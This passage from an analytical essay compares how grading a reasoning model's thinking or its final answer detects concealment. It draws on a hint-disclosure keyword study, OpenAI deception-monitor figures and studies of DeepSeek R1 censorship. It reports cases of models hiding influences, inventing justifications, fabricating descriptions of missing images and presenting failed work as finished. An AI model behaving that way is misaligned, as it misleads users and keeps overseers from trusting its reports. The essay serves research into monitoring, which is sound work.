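This produced roughly 35,000 outputs. Young kept the 10,506 in which the model gave the wrong answer suggested by the hint, then searched the thinking and the final answer separately for keywords. For the professor hint, the words were "professor", "expert" and "authority". For the unauthorised answer key, they were "unauthorized", "stolen", "leaked" and "confidential". Young counted a single keyword as acknowledging the hint.

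| Where a keyword appeared | Outputs | Share | Outputs expected if the two texts were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking only | 5,820 | 55.4% | 6,194 |
| Thinking and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% | 3,028 |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% | 862 |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% | 422 |

All these outputs would score zero if graded on the accuracy of their answers, because Young selected them for being wrong. By Young's keyword test, grading only the answer would record disclosure of the hint in 32.8% of cases, while grading only the thinking would record it in 87.8%. Grading both would add only 48 cases to the thinking-only total.

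The share of outputs with a keyword only in the thinking varied widely between models:

| Model | Outputs that gave the hint's answer | Keyword in thinking only |
|---|---|---|
| Step-3.5-Flash | 757 | 94.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 819 | 93.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 903 | 92.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 1,018 | 88.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 565 | 84.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 609 | 58.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 998 | 43.7% |
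| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 925 | 36.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 635 | 32.6% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 745 | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,208 | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,324 | 19.6% |

The two models with the least divergence, Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-R1, also gave the hint's wrong answer most often. R1 gave the professor's answer on 328 of the 498 questions. Grading on disclosure alone would rank these two models near the top, even though the hints misled them most.

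Divergence also varied with the type of hint. It was most common when the hint referred to the model's supposed earlier answer (72.2%) or the unauthorised answer key (62.7%). It was least common for the professor hint (38.7%), which models mentioned in both the thinking and the answer 58.8% of the time.

### How much of the 55.4% is concealment

Some of the keywords are ordinary words. The list includes "source", "pattern", "sequence", "evaluation" and "consistent", any of which could appear in a discussion of a science question with no connection to the hint. Thinking has more room for such accidents. If a stray keyword turned up once in every 5,000 words on average, the chance of finding at least one would be

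1 − e^(−3,000/5,000) ≈ 45% in 3,000 words of thinking

1 − e^(−100/5,000) ≈ 2% in a 100-word answer

A model that never mentioned the hint would then often seem to mention it only in the thinking. This can't explain the whole result, because the unauthorised-key hint had an above-average rate of divergence, and it used words such as "stolen" and "leaked", which rarely appear by accident in exam questions.

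Answer length is a more serious problem. Young read more than 60 outputs closely and found that the models with the most divergence usually answered with a single letter. gpt-oss-120b, for example, used no keywords in its 819 answers. A bare "B" contains no explanation, so it can't mention the hint. Much of the variation between models may therefore reflect how much they explain rather than how readily they disclose an influence. A better test would ask every model to explain its answer and then check whether the explanation mentioned the hint.

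The expected numbers in the table support this reading. They are calculated as if the thinking and answers used keywords at their actual overall rates but had no other connection. In that case, there would have been 6,194 thinking-only outputs, slightly more than the 5,820 Young found. Answers were more likely to mention the hint when the thinking did (36.9% of cases) than when it didn't (3.7%).

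Young emphasises that there were 121 thinking-only outputs for every answer-only output, compared with an expected ratio of about 15 to 1, and takes this as confirmation that the divergence is systematic. But the same 374 outputs account for the difference in every row, because once the overall rates are fixed, having 374 fewer answer-only outputs than expected also means having 374 fewer thinking-only ones. The result shows that answers rarely mention a hint that the thinking leaves out. It adds no evidence that models filter hints out of their answers beyond the fact that answers mention hints less often than the thinking does.

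Length limits add a smaller distortion, because an answer may be cut off before it mentions the hint. About 6.5% of outputs hit a limit, and Young estimates that this changed the overall rate by at most about 3 percentage points. The distortion matters more for Step-3.5-Flash, which hit the limit in 27% of its outputs.

A few of the examples do look like concealment. In one, R1 acknowledged in its thinking that the evidence supports option B, but its answer defended the hinted option, D, with a medical explanation that appears nowhere in the thinking. The user receives an invented argument for a choice the model made for another reason. Step-3.5-Flash answered the same question by citing "the provided answer key" without disclosing that the key was improperly obtained. The keyword search counts both answers as omitting the hint, although Step-3.5-Flash disclosed part of it. Young doesn't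 estimate how common either pattern is.

These omissions don't have to contradict the thinking, and a short answer has to leave out most of the thinking anyway. An omission matters when the missing information would change how much the user trusts the answer. In Young's test, the user's own prompt contained the hint, so a real user would already know about it. It would be worse to leave out an influence the user can't see, such as a dubious web page the model found by itself.

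### Misleading answers in ordinary use

In its 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI estimated how often answers misrepresent the thinking in everyday conversations, which planted hints can't show. It defined deception as an answer that misrepresents the model's reasoning or its actions. A monitor read the thinking in a large sample of conversations resembling real use and flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% of those from GPT-5's thinking model.

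On an internal dataset, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive conversations. The share of correct flags may have been lower in real use if deception was rarer there. Even though the deception rates include some fairly minor cases, they are much lower than Young's 55.4%, partly because Young looked only at outputs in which the model had given the wrong answer suggested by a hint, and partly because leaving something out isn't always deceptive.

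The rate can be much higher when a model is missing information it needs. When OpenAI asked models about images it had removed, 87% of o3's responses were deceptive, compared with 9% for GPT-5's thinking model. A grader that sees only the answer could catch an invented description if it knew the image was missing. In ordinary conversations, it would often have no way to know what the model had done, but the thinking could reveal it.

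Sometimes the thinking looks more honest than the answer. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes tests in which a model's tools don't work and a monitor has to detect whether the model hides this. GPT-5.6 Sol's thinking often mentioned the failure and sometimes included a plan to disclose it, but its answer could still present unverified work as finished. A monitor that read only the thinking missed these cases, because the misleading claim was in the answer. A grader that read only the answer would see the claim, but couldn't recognise it as false without knowing that the tools had failed.

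### DeepSeek and politically sensitive topics

The thinking may also contain material that a developer or government doesn't want in the answer. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) tested R1 on 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China. They used DeepSeek's online service in February and March 2025 and asked in Mandarin for a comment on each topic. For comparison, they included 20 topics unrelated to China, such as global warming and the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal.

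They split each topic into words and counted how many appeared in the thinking and in the answer:

relevance score = 100 × (topic words in the answer) / (topic words in the thinking)

Twelve topics produced an error or an empty reply. For all the others, the thinking contained at least one of the topic's words. In 72 of the 646 cases (11.1%), the answer contained none of them, which gave it a relevance score of zero. This happened most often with specific events and with topics such as politics, the legal system and history. None of the 20 comparison topics scored zero.

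Grading only the answers for staying on topic, using the same word count, would have failed 84 of the 646 outputs, 12 because they had no reply and 72 because the reply used none of the topic's words. Grading only the thinking would have failed just the 12 without a reply. The answer is enough to detect the evasion here, but the thinking adds evidence that the model had recognised the topic, which makes a misunderstanding less likely.

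The word count is a crude measure, because an answer can discuss a topic in other words. The comparison group is also small. Even if ordinary topics had the same 11.1% rate, a sample of 20 would contain no such answers about 9.5% of the time:

(1 − 0.111)²⁰ ≈ 0.095

However, the sensitive topics also had lower relevance scores overall, and that difference was statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues also looked for subtler changes, in answers that stayed on topic but dropped or reworded part of the thinking. To estimate how R1 would have answered without censorship, they gave its thinking to another DeepSeek model, V3, and compared the words in V3's reply with those in R1's answer. For topics about specific events, "transparency" appeared in V3's reply but not in R1's answer 52 times. For broader topics, R1 used "government" less often than V3 in 77 cases and more often in 29. It used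 "innovation", a word common in the Communist Party's main newspaper, more often than V3 in 49 cases and less often in 17.

These comparisons are much weaker evidence than the 72 off-topic answers. Qiu and colleagues assumed that R1's thinking goes to a base model that then writes the answer, but R1 writes both texts itself. V3 would probably use different words from R1 even if neither censored anything. The words missing from R1's answers also include "suggestion", "improve" and "dimension", which V3 might have used because it treated the thinking as a draft to review. V3 is also a DeepSeek model, so it may have censored some of the material the comparison was supposed to reveal.

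A model can censor an answer without showing any thinking. For *R1dacted* (2025), Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues collected about 10,000 English prompts that R1 censored but other models did not. On these prompts, R1 left its thinking empty and gave a stock statement favourable to China 97.3% of the time and a refusal otherwise. A grader that saw only the thinking would have nothing to read in these cases, while one that saw only the answers could detect both kinds of response.
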